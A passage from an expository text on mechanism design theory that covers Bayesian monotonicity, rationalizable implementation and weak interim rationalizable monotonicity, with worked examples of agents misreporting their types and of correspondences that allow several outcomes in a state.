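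A deception depends on types, so it cannot vary within an agent's information cell. C has the same information in states 1 and 3, so C cannot lie in state 1 without also lying in state 3. Suppose the residents want to blame pipe 2 whenever pipe 1 leaks and to tell the truth otherwise. C would have to report a leak in pipe 2 in state 1, and therefore also in state 3. But in state 3, B truthfully reports a leak in pipe 3, and everybody would lose their water.

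Each resident has four possible plans: tell the truth, always report a leak, always report a dry pipe, or always report the opposite of what they found. That makes 64 combinations, but only four of them produce consistent reports in all three states. Suppose that A reports a leak after finding a dry pipe. In states 2 and 3, B and C must then both report dry pipes, whatever they have found. In state 1, A must report the leak, since nobody else will. The three residents therefore always report as if the state were 1. The same reasoning for B and C gives the combinations that always report state 2 and state 3. If nobody with a dry pipe ever reports a leak, whoever finds the leak must report it, so everyone tells the truth.

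If the residents all knew the state, they could coordinate on replacing each of the three states with any of the three, which gives 27 consistent plans, 26 of them dishonest. With partial knowledge, they have only three undetectable lies.

### Bayesian monotonicity

To eliminate a deception, the planner needs someone with a reason to expose it. Write f∘α for the outcomes that result when agents use the deception α and the planner applies f to their reports. A rule satisfies *Bayesian monotonicity* if, whenever f∘α differs from f in some possible state, there are an agent i, a type t_i and an alternative plan y, which depends only on the others' reports, such that

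U_i(y∘α | t_i) > U_i(f∘α | t_i), and U_i(f | t̃_i) ≥ U_i(y | t̃_i) for every type t̃_i of agent i.

The first inequality gives the whistle-blower a reason to request y when the others are lying. The second ensures that the whistle-blower would not request y if the others were honest. It must hold for all the whistle-blower's types, because the planner does not know which type is making the request.

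Full implementation in Bayesian equilibrium requires this condition, for the following reason:

1. Suppose that a mechanism implements f, and take an equilibrium that produces it. Under the deception α, each type sends the equilibrium message of the type it imitates, and the outcomes are f∘α.
2. If f∘α is wrong in some possible state, this behaviour cannot be an equilibrium. Some type t_i must gain by sending a different message m.
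3. Let y be the plan that gives, for each combination of the others' types, the outcome of m against their original equilibrium messages. Then t_i prefers y∘α to f∘α.
4. In the original equilibrium, every type of agent i could also have sent m, and none would have gained. So none of them prefers y to f.

The residents' rule satisfies the condition, and the whistle-blower need not know the state. Suppose the residents always report as if the state were 2. In state 1, A knows that pipe 1 leaks but will not complain, because the lie saves the patio. C has found pipe 2 dry and thinks pipe 1 leaks with probability 3/4. C can ask, "If A and B both report dry pipes, dig up pipe 1, and otherwise cut off the water." Under the lie, this request raises C's expected utility from 4 to 5.5. If the others were honest, it would lower C's expected utility by at least 2, whatever C's type.

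B can make a similar request against the lie that the state is always 3, and C can object to the lie that it is always 1 after finding the leak in pipe 2. The remaining deceptions sometimes produce inconsistent reports, and they have whistle-blowers too. If the outcome is wrong in state 2 or 3, whoever found the leak can ask the planner to dig up that pipe. The only deception that produces a wrong outcome in state 1 alone is A hiding the leak, and A would rather admit to it than lose the water.

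Palfrey gives an example in which majority rule fails. Three people choose between two options, such as a park and a garage, and each prefers the park with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Suppose that everybody always claims to prefer the park. Someone who prefers the garage would like a plan that builds it when the other two both ask for the park. If the others were honest, this plan would build the garage at least 0.8² = 64% of the time, while an honest vote for the garage would succeed only 36% of the time. The person would therefore want the plan even if nobody were lying, so the planner cannot treat a request for it as evidence of a lie. Any mechanism that produces the majority's choice in one equilibrium has another in which the park always wins, although in a simple vote no one can do better than to vote honestly.

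The argument assumes that the planner must choose one option outright, but a lottery can expose this particular lie. Suppose that a complaint leads to the garage with probability 1/2 if the other two ask for the park, and to the park otherwise. When the others are honest, a person who prefers the garage gets it with probability 0.36 by voting but only 0.32 by complaining, and a person who prefers the park loses even more by complaining. But when everyone claims to prefer the park, a complaint raises the chance of the garage from 0 to 1/2.

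The planner's difficulty would also disappear if the three people knew one another's preferences. The other two would then report that the complainer prefers the park, and the complainer's request for the garage would be credible evidence against them, as Carla's request for the park was evidence against David and Emma. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) studies how such knowledge can help a planner by removing unwanted equilibria.

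### From necessary to sufficient conditions

Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, credit Postlewaite and Schmeidler with showing that Bayesian monotonicity is necessary. For sufficiency, Postlewaite and Schmeidler assumed at least three agents, non-exclusive information and a strong form of the condition. They let the planner accept any of several rules, which requires another condition, *closure*. If it is common knowledge whether an event has occurred, the agents may follow one acceptable rule when it has and another when it has not, so the planner must also accept that combination. Closure is trivial when there is only one rule. Saglam (2008), in *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation*, characterises when closure holds automatically. It always does for the residents, because their meet has only one cell.

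Wettstein expected implementation theory to run into difficulties if it dropped the assumption of non-exclusive information. Palfrey and Srivastava (1986), in *On Bayesian Implementable Allocations*, showed that partial knowledge already affected which familiar goals a planner could implement. When agents know the state, a planner can implement the efficient allocations and the core allocations, which no group can improve on by trading among themselves. With incomplete information, neither is implementable in general. Under certain conditions, a planner can still implement envy-free allocations, in which nobody prefers another person's share, and those that arise when traders also learn from market prices.

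*Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies* (1989), by the same two economists, drops the assumption of non-exclusive information. In economies where agents trade goods, it shows that incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are necessary and, with three or more agents and a slightly stronger incentive condition, sufficient. Jackson's *Bayesian Implementation* (1991) proves that closure, incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient in economic environments with at least three agents. Roughly, in these environments the planner can always make somebody better off without knowing their type, for example by giving them money. In other environments, the conditions are sufficient if Bayesian monotonicity is replaced by a condition that combines monotonicity with a version of no veto power. Duggan's *Bayesian Implementation*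 (1995) extends Jackson's results to general sets of types.

Palfrey describes a version of the mechanism for economies in which every combination of types is possible:

- Each agent reports a type and either the number 0, a positive integer or an alternative plan that does not depend on the agent's own type.
- If everybody sends 0, the planner applies f to the reported types.
- If exactly one agent requests a plan y, the planner grants it only if no type of that agent would prefer y to f when the others are honest. Otherwise the planner applies f.
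- If two or more agents send something other than 0, whoever named the highest integer receives all the goods.

In the last case, at least one agent always wants to name a higher integer, so that case has no equilibrium. When everybody sends 0, Bayesian monotonicity ensures that some agent objects to any deception that changes the outcome. Unlike the canonical mechanism for agents who know the state, this one does not compare the agents' reports. The others cannot confirm what an agent reports, so incentive compatibility has to deter each agent from lying when the others tell the truth.

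Bayesian monotonicity is demanding, and Serrano and Vohra point out that many well-known rules for exchange economies violate it. The proof that it is necessary assumes that each agent's information stays fixed throughout the mechanism. Wettstein shows that if the planner can send agents signals between two rounds of messages, changing their beliefs, a weaker form of monotonicity is sufficient when information is non-exclusive.

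Whitmeyer uses money instead. Suppose that types are independent, each agent's utility depends only on their own type and the outcome, and payments are unlimited. If honesty is strictly best when others are honest, the planner can make it the only equilibrium by adding payments that work like bets on how often the agents use each report. For example, suppose that two agents would each report "high" half the time if they were honest. The first wins the bet if their reports match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second always reported "high", the first would do the same, and the second would then want to switch. Large enough bets therefore push each report towards its honest frequency. Since types are independent, only the frequencies of the other's reports matter to each agent, so honesty is the best reply.

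This solution depends on agents having correct expectations. An agent who expects the other to report "high" has a reason to match or avoid that report, whatever their own type. With large bets, both truthful and false reports are therefore rationalizable for every type, even when the payments leave only one equilibrium.

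## Which rules can be implemented under partial knowledge

Bayesian monotonicity is the key condition for a planner who relies on the agents to play an equilibrium. For a planner who assumes only that rationality is common knowledge, Kunimoto and colleagues found a condition that is necessary and almost sufficient, in a 2020 working paper that they revised and published in 2024. Like Bayesian monotonicity, their condition requires a whistle-blower for every deception that changes the outcome. But there are more deceptions to refute, and the whistle-blower has more ways to refute them, so neither condition implies the other.

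### Deceptions with several versions

In a pure equilibrium each type sends one message, so a deception only needs to assign one false type to each true type. Under rationalizability a type may have several messages it could reasonably send, as the residents with the leaking pipe did. A deception β must therefore give each type t_i a *set* of types β_i(t_i) that it might imitate. Kunimoto and colleagues include t_i itself in the set, which simplifies the proofs. The deception is *unacceptable* if the agents can imitate some combination of types for which f prescribes a different outcome than it does for their true types.

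To refute a set-valued deception, the planner needs a single type that will object to one of its own lies whichever versions of the deception it expects from the others. A separate whistle-blower for each version is not enough. When Carla and David could each expose only one of two false reports, both reports survived, because each could expect the report that only the other would expose.

### What the whistle-blower can ask for

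Under Bayesian monotonicity, the whistle-blower has to use a single plan that none of its types would want if the others were honest.

Rationalizability allows a weaker test because different types of one agent may hold different beliefs about how the same opponents will behave, as Ann's two types did about Bob. In an equilibrium, both types would have to expect the same behaviour from him.

A planner can use this freedom by having each agent name a type for every other agent. The whistle-blower submits a separate plan for each of its own types, and the planner uses the plan for the type that the others have named. If type t_i expects the others to name t_i, it cares only about the plan for t_i. That plan must be unattractive to t_i but may be attractive to the agent's other types.

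Formally, call a plan y *permitted* for type t_i if it either gives t_i exactly what f does or is strictly worse when the others are honest:

y(s) = f(t_i, s) for all types s of the others, or U_i(f | t_i) > U_i(y | t_i).

Now suppose that t_i might imitate t′_i, and that this lie can change the outcome. Let ψ(s, r, k) be the probability t_i gives to the event that the others have types s, imitate types r and respond to agent i as if it had type k. In the mechanism just described, k is the type they name. The belief ψ must satisfy two requirements:

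- The others imitate only types that the deception allows them to imitate.
- The total probability of each s is the one that t_i's interim beliefs give it.

The deception is *weakly refutable* if there are such types t_i and t′_i for which, whatever the belief ψ, some collection f′ of plans satisfies

Σ ψ(s, r, k) u_i(f′(k, r); t_i, s) > Σ ψ(s, r, k) u_i(f(t′_i, r); t_i, s),

where the plan f′(k, ·) is permitted for type k, for every k. Here u_i(x; t_i, s) is the utility of x to type t_i when the others have types s. The left side is what t_i expects from complaining and the right side is what it expects from the lie. The whistle-blower may choose a different collection for each belief, but one type must be able to do this for every belief.

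A rule satisfies *weak interim rationalizable monotonicity*, or weak IRM, if every unacceptable deception is weakly refutable. The name comes from *interim rationalizable monotonicity* (IRM), an older condition that Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proposed in a 2008 working paper. IRM requires the whistle-blower to have one plan that does not depend on k and is therefore permitted for all its types. Kunimoto and colleagues show that IRM implies both weak IRM and Bayesian monotonicity.

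### Why the condition is necessary

The proof shows that if a mechanism implements f, a deception that is not weakly refutable cannot change the outcome.

1. For each type k of agent i, fix a rationalizable message and a belief that justifies it. Under this belief, any message m that agent i could send gives a plan, namely the outcome k would expect for each combination of the others' types. This plan is permitted for k. If it differed from f but was just as good for k, then m would also be a best reply and therefore rationalizable, and it would have to give the outcomes of f.
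2. Let each type send any message that is rationalizable for a type it might imitate.
3. Suppose t_i sends a message of t′_i. Since t_i cannot refute the deception, there is a belief ψ under which no collection of permitted plans is better than this lie. We can turn ψ into a belief about messages: in the event (s, r, k), the others send what type k expects types r to send. Any alternative message m then gives t_i one permitted plan for each k, so it is no better than the lie.
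4. Each message in the deception is therefore a best reply to some belief about the others' messages in the deception. All of them are rationalizable, so they must all give the right outcome.

Step 3 introduces the dependence on k. The others may send different messages in response to different types of agent i, so a single message m can lead to a different plan for each k.

Weak IRM also implies the strict incentive condition from the previous section. Consider a deception in which t_i sometimes imitates t′_i, everyone else is honest, and the lie can change the outcome. Only t_i can refute this deception. t_i may believe that the others are honest and respond to it as t_i, and the request must then be better than lying. But the request is permitted for t_i, so it is no better than honesty. Honesty must therefore be strictly better than lying.

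Strictly speaking, the theorem says that if f is implementable, some rule equivalent to f satisfies weak IRM.

### A mechanism with four-part messages

To show that the condition is also almost sufficient, Kunimoto and colleagues construct a mechanism that works for two or more agents. Each message has four parts:

1. a type for every agent, including the sender
2. a positive integer
3. for each of the sender's own types, a plan that this type would not prefer to f if the others were honest
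4. an outcome

If every agent names the integer 1, the planner applies f to what the agents report about themselves. If exactly one agent names a larger integer n, the planner looks up the type that the others attribute to this agent and uses the agent's plan for that type with probability n/(n + 1). With the remaining probability, the planner uses a fallback, a mixture of all the plans the agent could have submitted for that type. If the others disagree about the agent's type, the planner uses the plan for a type fixed in advance. If several agents name larger integers, a lottery picks one agent, who gets the outcome in part 4 with a probability that rises with that agent's integer. Otherwise the planner uses a mixture of all outcomes.

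The fallback has to be worse for the agent than something the agent can ask for. Because the fallback mixes all the available plans, this requirement is met unless the agent is indifferent among all of them. The *weak no-worst-rule* condition excludes such indifference by requiring that, for every type and every belief about the others' types and reports, there are two available plans that the type values differently.

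The proof that the mechanism works has three steps. First, no rationalizable message contains an integer above 1, because a larger integer would always be better, as in the integer games discussed earlier. Second, the types that agents might report for themselves in rationalizable messages form a deception, which must be acceptable. Otherwise, weak IRM would guarantee a whistle-blower who does better by naming a large integer and submitting the plans in f′. Third, honesty is rationalizable. A type t_i can expect the others to be honest about themselves and to name t_i. Lying is then no better because of the incentive condition, and complaining is no better because the plan for t_i is unattractive to t_i.

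Jain and Lombardi (2022), in *On Interim Rationalizable Monotonicity*, show that a rule can be implemented without satisfying the weak no-worst-rule condition. In their example, each of two players has two equally likely types, and a rule assigns a different outcome to each of the four combinations. If player 2 has the first type, player 1 is indifferent between all outcomes, which violates the condition. Yet the direct mechanism implements the rule. Player 2 does best to report honestly whatever player 1 reports. Player 1 can then expect player 2 to be honest, and strictly prefers to report honestly when player 2 has the second type. Two rounds of deleting reports that are never a best response therefore leave only honest reports.

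In such cases, some types have nothing to lose in the first round, so a mechanism can remove their lies only in later rounds. Jain and Lombardi design a mechanism whose fallbacks account for this order, and conclude that weak IRM alone is necessary and sufficient.

### A rule that no mechanism implements in equilibrium

Kunimoto and colleagues give an example of a rule that satisfies weak IRM but not Bayesian monotonicity. The labels are changed here for easier reading. Agent 1 has type L, M or N, agent 2 has type P or Q, and the outcomes are a, b, c, d, v and w. Each cell gives agent 1's utility, then agent 2's.

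| Types | a | b | c | d | v | w | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, P | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 0 | a |
| L, Q | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 | b |
| M, P | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | c |
| M, Q | 4, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | d |
| N, P | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | c |
| N, Q | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 5, 0 | d |

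The rule selects the outcome with the highest total utility. It prescribes the same outcomes for M and N, but when agent 2 has type Q, M's favorite outcome is v and N's is w.

The types have these beliefs:

- L gives P probability 0.99 and Q probability 0.01.
- M and N are both certain of Q.
- P thinks L, M and N equally likely.
- Q is certain of M.

Some of these beliefs can be false. If agent 1 has type L and agent 2 has type Q, for instance, agent 1 considers the true state possible, but agent 2 is certain that agent 1 has type M. Type Q therefore has only a belief about agent 1's type, not knowledge of it. In four of the six states, one of the agents is certain of something false. The planner has to follow the rule in all six, because in each state at least one agent considers that state possible.

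Honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, so partial implementation is easy. The trouble is a deception in which L imitates M, P imitates Q and the other types are honest. The planner then always hears M or N from agent 1 and Q from agent 2, and always chooses d. This is wrong in four states. To satisfy Bayesian monotonicity, the rule would need a whistle-blower with a single plan that no type of the same agent would want if the other were honest. None of the five types can fill this role:

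- **P** has no complaint, because d is at least as good for P as any other outcome, whatever agent 1's type.
- **Q** is certain of M, who is honest. Any plan that Q prefers under the deception is therefore also one that Q would prefer if everyone were honest.
- **M** and **N** are certain of Q, who is honest, so the same applies to them.
- **L** gets 3 from d if agent 2 has type P and would like a, v or w, which are each worth 4. But a request has to work against a report of Q, and M and N both expect such a report even when everyone is honest. They get 3 from d, so M would ask for v, N would ask for w, and both would ask for a.

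L could try an even lottery over v and w, but this gives M and N 3.5 each, which is still more than 3. Replacing a third of the lottery with b, which is worth 2 to both, lowers their payoffs to 3. But b is worth nothing to L against P, so the new lottery gives L only 2.67 in that case, less than the 3 from d. No other lottery does better than d. The rule therefore violates Bayesian monotonicity, so no mechanism can fully implement it in Bayesian equilibrium.

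### How a plan for each type solves the problem

Under weak IRM, L can submit a different plan for each type that agent 2 might name. Kunimoto and colleagues use the following collection:

| Agent 2 names | Outcome if agent 2 reports P | Outcome if agent 2 reports Q |
|---|---|---|
| L | a | v with probability 2/3, w with probability 1/3 |
| M | a | w |
| N | a | c with probability 1/5, v with probability 4/5 |

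Each row has to be worse than the rule only for the type named in it. If agent 2 is honest, L expects 3.99 from the rule and about 3.987 from the first row. M gets 3 from the rule and 2 from the second row, and N gets 3 from the rule and 2.2 from the third. N would prefer the second row to the rule, and M would prefer the third, but this does not matter if each expects agent 2 to name its true type.

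The collection gives L more than imitating M or N does, in every case that can arise:

| Agent 2's true type | Agent 2's report | L's utility from the lie | L's utility from the request if agent 2 names L, M or N |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 0 | 4, 4 or 4 |
| P | Q | 3 | 4, 4 or 3.2 |
| Q | P | 3 | 4, 4 or 4 |
| Q | Q | 2 | 2.67, 4 or 2.2 |

L therefore prefers the request whatever L believes about agent 2, and this refutes every deception in which L imitates M or N.

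The remaining deceptions are easier to refute, because L is now honest. If Q sometimes imitates P, Q expects at most 1 from the lie, since M's report leads to a if it is L and to c if it is M or N. Q can instead ask for b with probability 1/4 and w with probability 3/4, whatever agent 1 reports, which is worth 1.5 to Q but less than the rule when everyone is honest. If P sometimes imitates Q, P can ask for v if agent 1 reports L, and otherwise for d with a small chance of a. If M or N imitates L while agent 2 is honest, the liar gets b, worth 2, and would rather tell the truth and get 3.

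The rule also satisfies the weak no-worst-rule condition, so the four-part mechanism implements it in rationalizable messages.

The same mechanism has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, every type would know how agent 2 behaves, including which type of agent 1 Q names. Suppose Q names L. M can then submit a plan that gives a against P and v against Q. The mechanism allows this plan when Q names L, because it gives L 3.98, less than the 3.99 L gets from the rule. M is certain of facing Q, so the plan gives M 5 from v instead of 3 from d. M can also ask for v if Q names N, and N can ask for w if Q names M. M is therefore content with d only if Q is sure to name M, and N is content only if Q is sure to name N. Q cannot tell M from N, so at least one of them always gains by submitting such a plan. That type can always do better by choosing a larger integer, so it has no best reply.

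Rationalizability avoids this problem because M can expect Q to name M while N expects Q to name N. At least one of these beliefs is wrong, but the error does not affect the outcome as long as everyone names the integer 1, because nobody complains and the planner uses the named types only to deal with complaints.

### How much the example depends on its numbers

Bayesian monotonicity fails here only because M gives P zero probability. Suppose M gave P a probability of 0.01. M could expose the deception by asking for outcome a if agent 2 reports P, and for d with a 1% chance of v if agent 2 reports Q. When agent 2 is honest, this request gives M about 2.99, less than the 3 from the rule, and L and N would not want it either. Under the deception, the request still gives M about 2.99, but d alone gives only 2.97, so M would make the request.

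An outcome that both agents dislike would have a similar effect. Suppose the planner could impose a penalty worth −1 to each agent in every state. L could then ask for the penalty if agent 2 reports P, and for an even mixture of v and w with a 1/9 chance of the penalty if agent 2 reports Q. This request gives M and N exactly 3 when agent 2 is honest, so they have no reason to make it. Under the deception it gives L about 3.4, compared with 2.99 from d. Jain, Lombardi and Penta (2024), in *Strategically Robust Implementation*, add such an outcome to the example to simplify the mechanism, and state that the rule still cannot be implemented in equilibrium. With the outcome added, the deception above no longer supports that statement, although their mechanism also has no equilibrium.

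A planner who can impose fines or withhold everything may therefore gain nothing by giving up equilibrium in this case. In the published version, Kunimoto and colleagues make the point with several examples they describe as robust. They also show that the rules considered in well-studied classes of economic environments are implementable in rationalizable messages.

### The claim that the older condition was necessary

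Since IRM implies Bayesian monotonicity, the rule in the example also violates IRM. This contradicts a footnote in *Continuous Implementation* (2012), where Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux stated that IRM was necessary for rationalizable implementation. Their paper mainly studies rules that a planner can still achieve when the agents' beliefs differ slightly from those in the planner's model. It shows that a strict version of this requirement implies IRM, a result that Kunimoto and colleagues do not dispute. Together with the example, this result implies that the strict version is harder to achieve than rationalizable implementation.

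The footnote is wrong as stated but correct under an additional assumption. According to Jain and Lombardi, the 2008 working paper and Oury and Tercieux both concern mechanisms in which agents have the best replies needed for an equilibrium. Jain and Lombardi prove that a mechanism with a pure equilibrium can implement a rule in rationalizable messages exactly when the rule satisfies IRM. Requiring an equilibrium to exist thus strengthens the condition from weak IRM to IRM.

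In later work on the same paper, Kunimoto and colleagues show that the two conditions coincide when the rule is responsive, meaning that any change in one agent's type changes the outcome for some types of the others. This answers a question that the 2020 version left open. The example works only because the rule gives the same outcomes for two different types, M and N.

The two conditions also coincide for a planner who can use only finite mechanisms. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2008 that if a finite mechanism implements a rule in rationalizable messages, the rule satisfies IRM. Every finite mechanism also has an equilibrium, at least in mixed strategies. So no finite mechanism can implement the rule in the example.

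### Rationalizable and equilibrium implementation compared

For social choice functions under complete information, rationalizable implementation is harder than Nash implementation. A planner would expect this, because rationalizability allows everything that equilibrium allows and usually more. Xiong's mechanism for rationalizable implementation always has a Nash equilibrium, so any function that can be implemented in rationalizable messages can also be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux showed that the converse is false by giving an example of a function that is implementable only in equilibrium.

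Under incomplete information, some rules can be implemented in equilibrium but not in rationalizable messages. Palfrey's rule, for which agent 1 could add the word "truth" or "lie", is one example. Other rules, such as the one with the types L, M and N, can be implemented in rationalizable messages but not in equilibrium.

Rationalizability allows more solutions than equilibrium does, so it is harder to ensure that every solution gives the right outcome. But it is easier to ensure that a solution exists, so a mechanism can eliminate bad outcomes in a way that also eliminates every equilibrium. This method has no advantage under complete information. If agent 2 knew whether agent 1 was M or N, agent 2 could name the right type each time, and the beliefs that M and N need would both be correct.

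### Whether a mechanism without an equilibrium is a success

A mechanism that works for rationalizable messages has no bad equilibria either, but this is trivially true if it has no equilibrium at all. Jain and colleagues object that the planner may have chosen the wrong theory of play. If the agents follow a stricter theory under which the mechanism has no solution, nobody can predict what they will do.

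In the example, suppose agent 2 is known to name M whenever it has type Q. Type N then asks for w and names a large integer. If the integer is 1,000, the outcome is w with probability 0.999. N gains 2, but agent 2 loses the 3 it would have received from d. If agent 2 names N instead, type M can do the same with v. The planner gets the right outcome only while one of these types has a mistaken expectation, so the mechanism could fail if the agents learn from experience or talk to each other.

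One could reply that rationalizability is meant for situations in which nothing corrects mistaken expectations, such as the one-shot games Bernheim considers. If so, the lack of an equilibrium is not a defect, because the planner never expected one. The objection also does not apply to every stricter theory. In the example, the two agents' types together determine the state, so interim independent rationalizability gives the same messages as interim correlated rationalizability.

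But this reply does not remove the difficulty, because N can expect the wrong name without any experience. All three names are rationalizable for Q, so N cannot rule out M from common knowledge of rationality. If N does expect M, no message is a best reply. Rationalizability does not guarantee that every reasonable belief has a best reply. The planner's prediction thus fails for some agents who satisfy all the assumptions about what others will do, whether or not one thinks that agents play equilibria.

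Jain and colleagues propose a stricter test. However one chooses a non-empty set of rationalizable messages for each type, every message in these sets must be a best reply to some belief that the other agents send messages from their sets. If each set contains just one message, the messages must form an equilibrium. Under a mechanism that passes, the agents can settle on any convention within the rationalizable messages, and none of them will have a reason to abandon it. The four-part mechanism fails in the example because a convention in which Q always names M gives N a reason to complain.

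They prove that a planner can pass this test exactly when the rule satisfies a condition they call *iterative interim monotonicity*. It resembles IRM, but the plan must be unattractive to all of the whistle-blower's types both when the others are honest and when they imitate types that the rule treats alike. The result requires no side condition such as the weak no-worst-rule condition. However, fewer rules qualify, because the new condition is stronger than IRM, which is stronger than Bayesian monotonicity.

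A planner therefore has to decide how far to rely on mistaken expectations that happen to be harmless. If a rule satisfies IRM, the planner can avoid this decision, because some mechanism controls all the rationalizable outcomes and also has an equilibrium. If a rule satisfies only weak IRM, the guarantee covers rationalizable messages but not agents whose beliefs have no best reply. The later paper *Rationalizable Incentives* (Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano, 2025), on rules that allow several outcomes, uses only mechanisms in which best replies always exist.

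## Rules that allow several outcomes in a state

So far the planner has wanted one particular outcome in each state, but many goals allow several. Suppose a piano is worth 20 to its owner and 80 to a neighbour. A planner who wants it to go to whoever values it more, without making either worse off, will accept a sale at any price from 20 to 80. A *social choice correspondence* F describes such a goal by assigning a set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes to each state θ. A common choice is the set of *ex-post efficient* outcomes, those where, given the true state, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

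### Every acceptable outcome and no others

Kunimoto and Serrano (2019), in *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, require the mechanism's rationalised outcomes in each state θ to be exactly the acceptable ones, F(θ). Under *weak implementation*, all rationalised outcomes are acceptable, but some acceptable outcomes may never occur.

Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, give an example in which two agents know the state and rank four outcomes as follows, best first:

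| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | b, a, c, d | a, d, c, b |
| Agent 2 | c, a, b, d | c, d, a, b |
| Acceptable | a | a, b, c, d |

Agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 picks a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b |
| Bottom | d | c |

In state 1, agent 1 does better with Top whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 picks Left and the outcome is a. In state 2, agent 1 prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, and agent 2 prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. All four messages are therefore rationalizable, and so are all four outcomes. For example, outcome b results when agent 1 picks Top, expecting Left, and agent 2 picks Right, expecting Bottom. The mechanism therefore fully implements the rule.

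Maskin's definition of Nash implementation requires a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, for each acceptable outcome. No mechanism can meet this requirement for this rule, because the rule violates Maskin monotonicity. Outcome b is both agents' worst in state 2, so no outcome can move from below b to above it when the state changes to 1. Monotonicity would therefore require b to remain acceptable in state 1, but the rule excludes it.

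Mezzetti and Renou relax the definition by counting an outcome as reached if it lies in the *support* of some equilibrium, meaning that it occurs with positive probability when the agents may randomise. In state 2, the mechanism has a mixed equilibrium that gives all four outcomes positive probability. Jain's (2021) *Rationalizable implementation of social choice correspondences* applies the same idea to rationalizable outcomes. Jain's definition differs from Kunimoto and Serrano's when a mechanism uses lotteries. If rationalizable messages lead to a coin toss between a and c, Jain counts a and c as reached, whereas Kunimoto and Serrano count the coin toss itself as an outcome, so F must include it.

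### One reversal for a whole set

Maskin monotonicity would require a preference reversal that involves b, the outcome that drops out. The example instead has a reversal that involves d, another acceptable outcome. Agent 1 prefers d to c in state 2 and c to d in state 1.

Kunimoto and Serrano show that such a reversal is all that rationalizable implementation needs. A rule satisfies *uniform monotonicity* if, whenever F(θ) contains an outcome that F(θ′) does not, there are an agent i, some outcome a in F(θ) and a lottery z such that

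u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(z, θ) and u_i(z, θ′) > u_i(a, θ′).

The outcome a can differ from the one that drops out. If every F(θ) contains a single outcome, a is the only candidate, so the condition reduces to Maskin monotonicity.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose there is no such reversal between θ and θ′. An agent who sends a rationalizable message in θ expects only outcomes in F(θ), and nothing has moved above any of these in the agent's ranking in θ′. The message should therefore remain a best reply in θ′. If so, every message that is rationalizable in θ is also rationalizable in θ′, and F(θ′) contains F(θ).

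A message that is a best reply in θ may not be one in θ′ under the same belief, because a best reply has to be best only on average. Suppose that an agent values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2 in θ and at 0, 1.5 and 2 in θ′. No lottery that is at most as good as one of these outcomes in θ becomes better than it in θ′. But a message that the agent believes will lead to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability ties with the middle outcome in θ and is worse than it in θ′. Kunimoto and Serrano's proof overlooks this case because it keeps the agent's belief fixed. Their conclusion still holds, at least with finitely many outcomes, because the agent can hold a different belief. In this example, an agent who gives the best outcome a probability of at least 3/4 is again willing to send the message.

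An allocation of goods is *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is a common bundle that everybody finds exactly as good as their own share. Kunimoto and Serrano argue that the rule accepting all such allocations violates uniform monotonicity, because tastes can change so that every share is as attractive as before but no such bundle exists any longer.

For sufficiency, Kunimoto and Serrano assume at least three agents and three further conditions. In each state, every agent must like some lottery less than all the acceptable outcomes. No state's acceptable set may contain another's. If a state's acceptable set has several outcomes, the agents must not all have the same favourite among them in any other state. In their mechanism, each agent recommends an acceptable outcome for every state and names a number, and the sum of the numbers determines which agent is "king", the one whose recommendation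 counts. Agent 1 can recommend anything while expecting agent 2 to be king and to recommend agent 1's favourite. Agent 2 can likewise expect agent 3 to be king and to recommend agent 2's favourite, and so on round the circle.

The corresponding results for supports are similar. Mezzetti and Renou (2012) prove that *set-monotonicity* is necessary for implementation in mixed equilibrium, and that it is sufficient when combined with no veto power and at least three agents. Because their mechanism must work for all utilities that fit the agents' rankings, the 2010 version of their paper compares only outcomes, not lotteries. That version also shows that the rule accepting all Pareto-efficient outcomes satisfies a weak form of the condition but violates Maskin monotonicity. Jain proves that *r-monotonicity* is necessary for rationalizable implementation in supports, and that it is sufficient with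 some auxiliary conditions and at least three agents. Kunimoto and Serrano's 2016 draft used "set-monotonicity" for a different condition, which they now call uniform monotonicity.

### Incentives spread over a set

Under partial knowledge, the larger change is in the incentives. In *Rationalizable Incentives*, Kunimoto and colleagues write H for the set of all functions that select one acceptable outcome for each combination of types. A mechanism implements F if the rationalizable messages can produce every function in H and no others.

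This gives the goal a *product structure*, meaning that the planner judges each state separately and accepts any combination of acceptable outcomes across states. Ex-post efficiency has this structure. A town's goal lacks it if the town would accept a market that is always on Saturday or always on Sunday, but not one whose day changes with the weather.

If agents play an equilibrium, every function in H must satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility. Rationalizability requires only *setwise incentive compatibility*: for every agent i and every function f′ in H there is a function f in H such that

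U_i(f | t_i) ≥ U_i(f′; t′_i | t_i) for all types t_i and t′_i.

Honesty under f must be at least as good as any lie under f′. The proof assumes that every type has a best reply whenever it is sure which message each type of the others will send:

1. Take any f′ in H. Some choice of a rationalizable message for each type produces it.
2. Type t_i may expect the others to send these messages. Its best reply to that belief is also rationalizable.
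3. If every type of agent i replies in this way while the others send the messages from step 1, the result must again be a function in H. Call it f.
4. Type t_i could instead have sent the message that type t′_i uses in step 1, which would have given it the outcomes of f′ for t′_i. The best reply is at least as good, and this is the inequality.

In an equilibrium, the agent's own messages in step 1 would already be best replies, so f would have to equal f′. Under rationalizability, each agent may expect a different function. With a product structure, one function f_i per agent is enough, where f_i always selects that agent's favourite acceptable outcome.

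### An informed and an uninformed agent

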